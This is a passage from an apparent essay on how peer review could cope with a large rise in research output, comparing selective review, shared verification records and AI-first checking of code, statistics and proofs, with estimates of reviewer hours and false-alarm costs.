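| Left for people | All the reading and judging | Choosing papers and checking them in depth | Judging flags, evidence and importance |

If the number of papers grew tenfold and journals tried to review them all, but reviewers gave no more hours, a paper that now gets 15 hours of reviewing would get 90 minutes. With a hundred times the papers, it would get nine minutes. Even with the time reviewers spend now, peer review misses a lot. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had inserted.

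Reviewing only the results that others will rely on takes much less work, because the number of papers people can use grows more slowly than the number they can write. Researchers could publish most work unreviewed, and experts could check a paper closely when someone wants to base a treatment or a large project on it. But important papers often depend on obscure ones. Suppose a drug trial relies on five unreviewed laboratory results, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a reviewer who checks only the trial could miss an error in one of the laboratory results.

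Human review could scale further if researchers kept a shared record of partial checks. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) gives an example in which one researcher checks a paper's key lemma, another runs the code, and a reading group finds an unfair comparison. Most checks like these now end up in private notes and scattered posts, so later readers repeat the work. With a shared record, an expert could go straight to the parts nobody had checked. People would still have to decide which results are important enough to check, and some errors would do harm before anyone checked for them.

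Under the third arrangement, machines would rerun the code, recalculate the statistics, look up the references and check formal proofs before any person read the paper. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* recommends using AI for this kind of checking rather than to imitate reviewers' opinions. Persuasive writing would also have less influence on the results, because it can't change whether the code reproduces the published numbers.

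If research output grows *k* times, machines must do 1 − 1/*k* of the review work on each paper to keep human hours constant. That is 90% for ten times as many papers and 99% for a hundred times as many. If machines did only 60% of the work at ten times the output, people would still have to spend 400 million hours reviewing, or 45 hours per researcher.

False alarms could use up much of the time saved. The best system in Litvak's experiment made 512 comments on ten papers to catch 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had problems too, but someone has to check them. At five minutes per comment, checking all the comments would take 4.3 hours per paper, about as long as an ordinary review. Authors, who know their papers best, could do much of this checking before submitting.

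People would still have to judge whether an experiment could have happened as described, whether a formal theorem means what its authors say, and whether the result is worth anyone's time. They would also need to review a random sample of the papers that passed the machine checks. Without that, nobody would know how often the machines were wrong, especially once authors had learned to write papers that pass.
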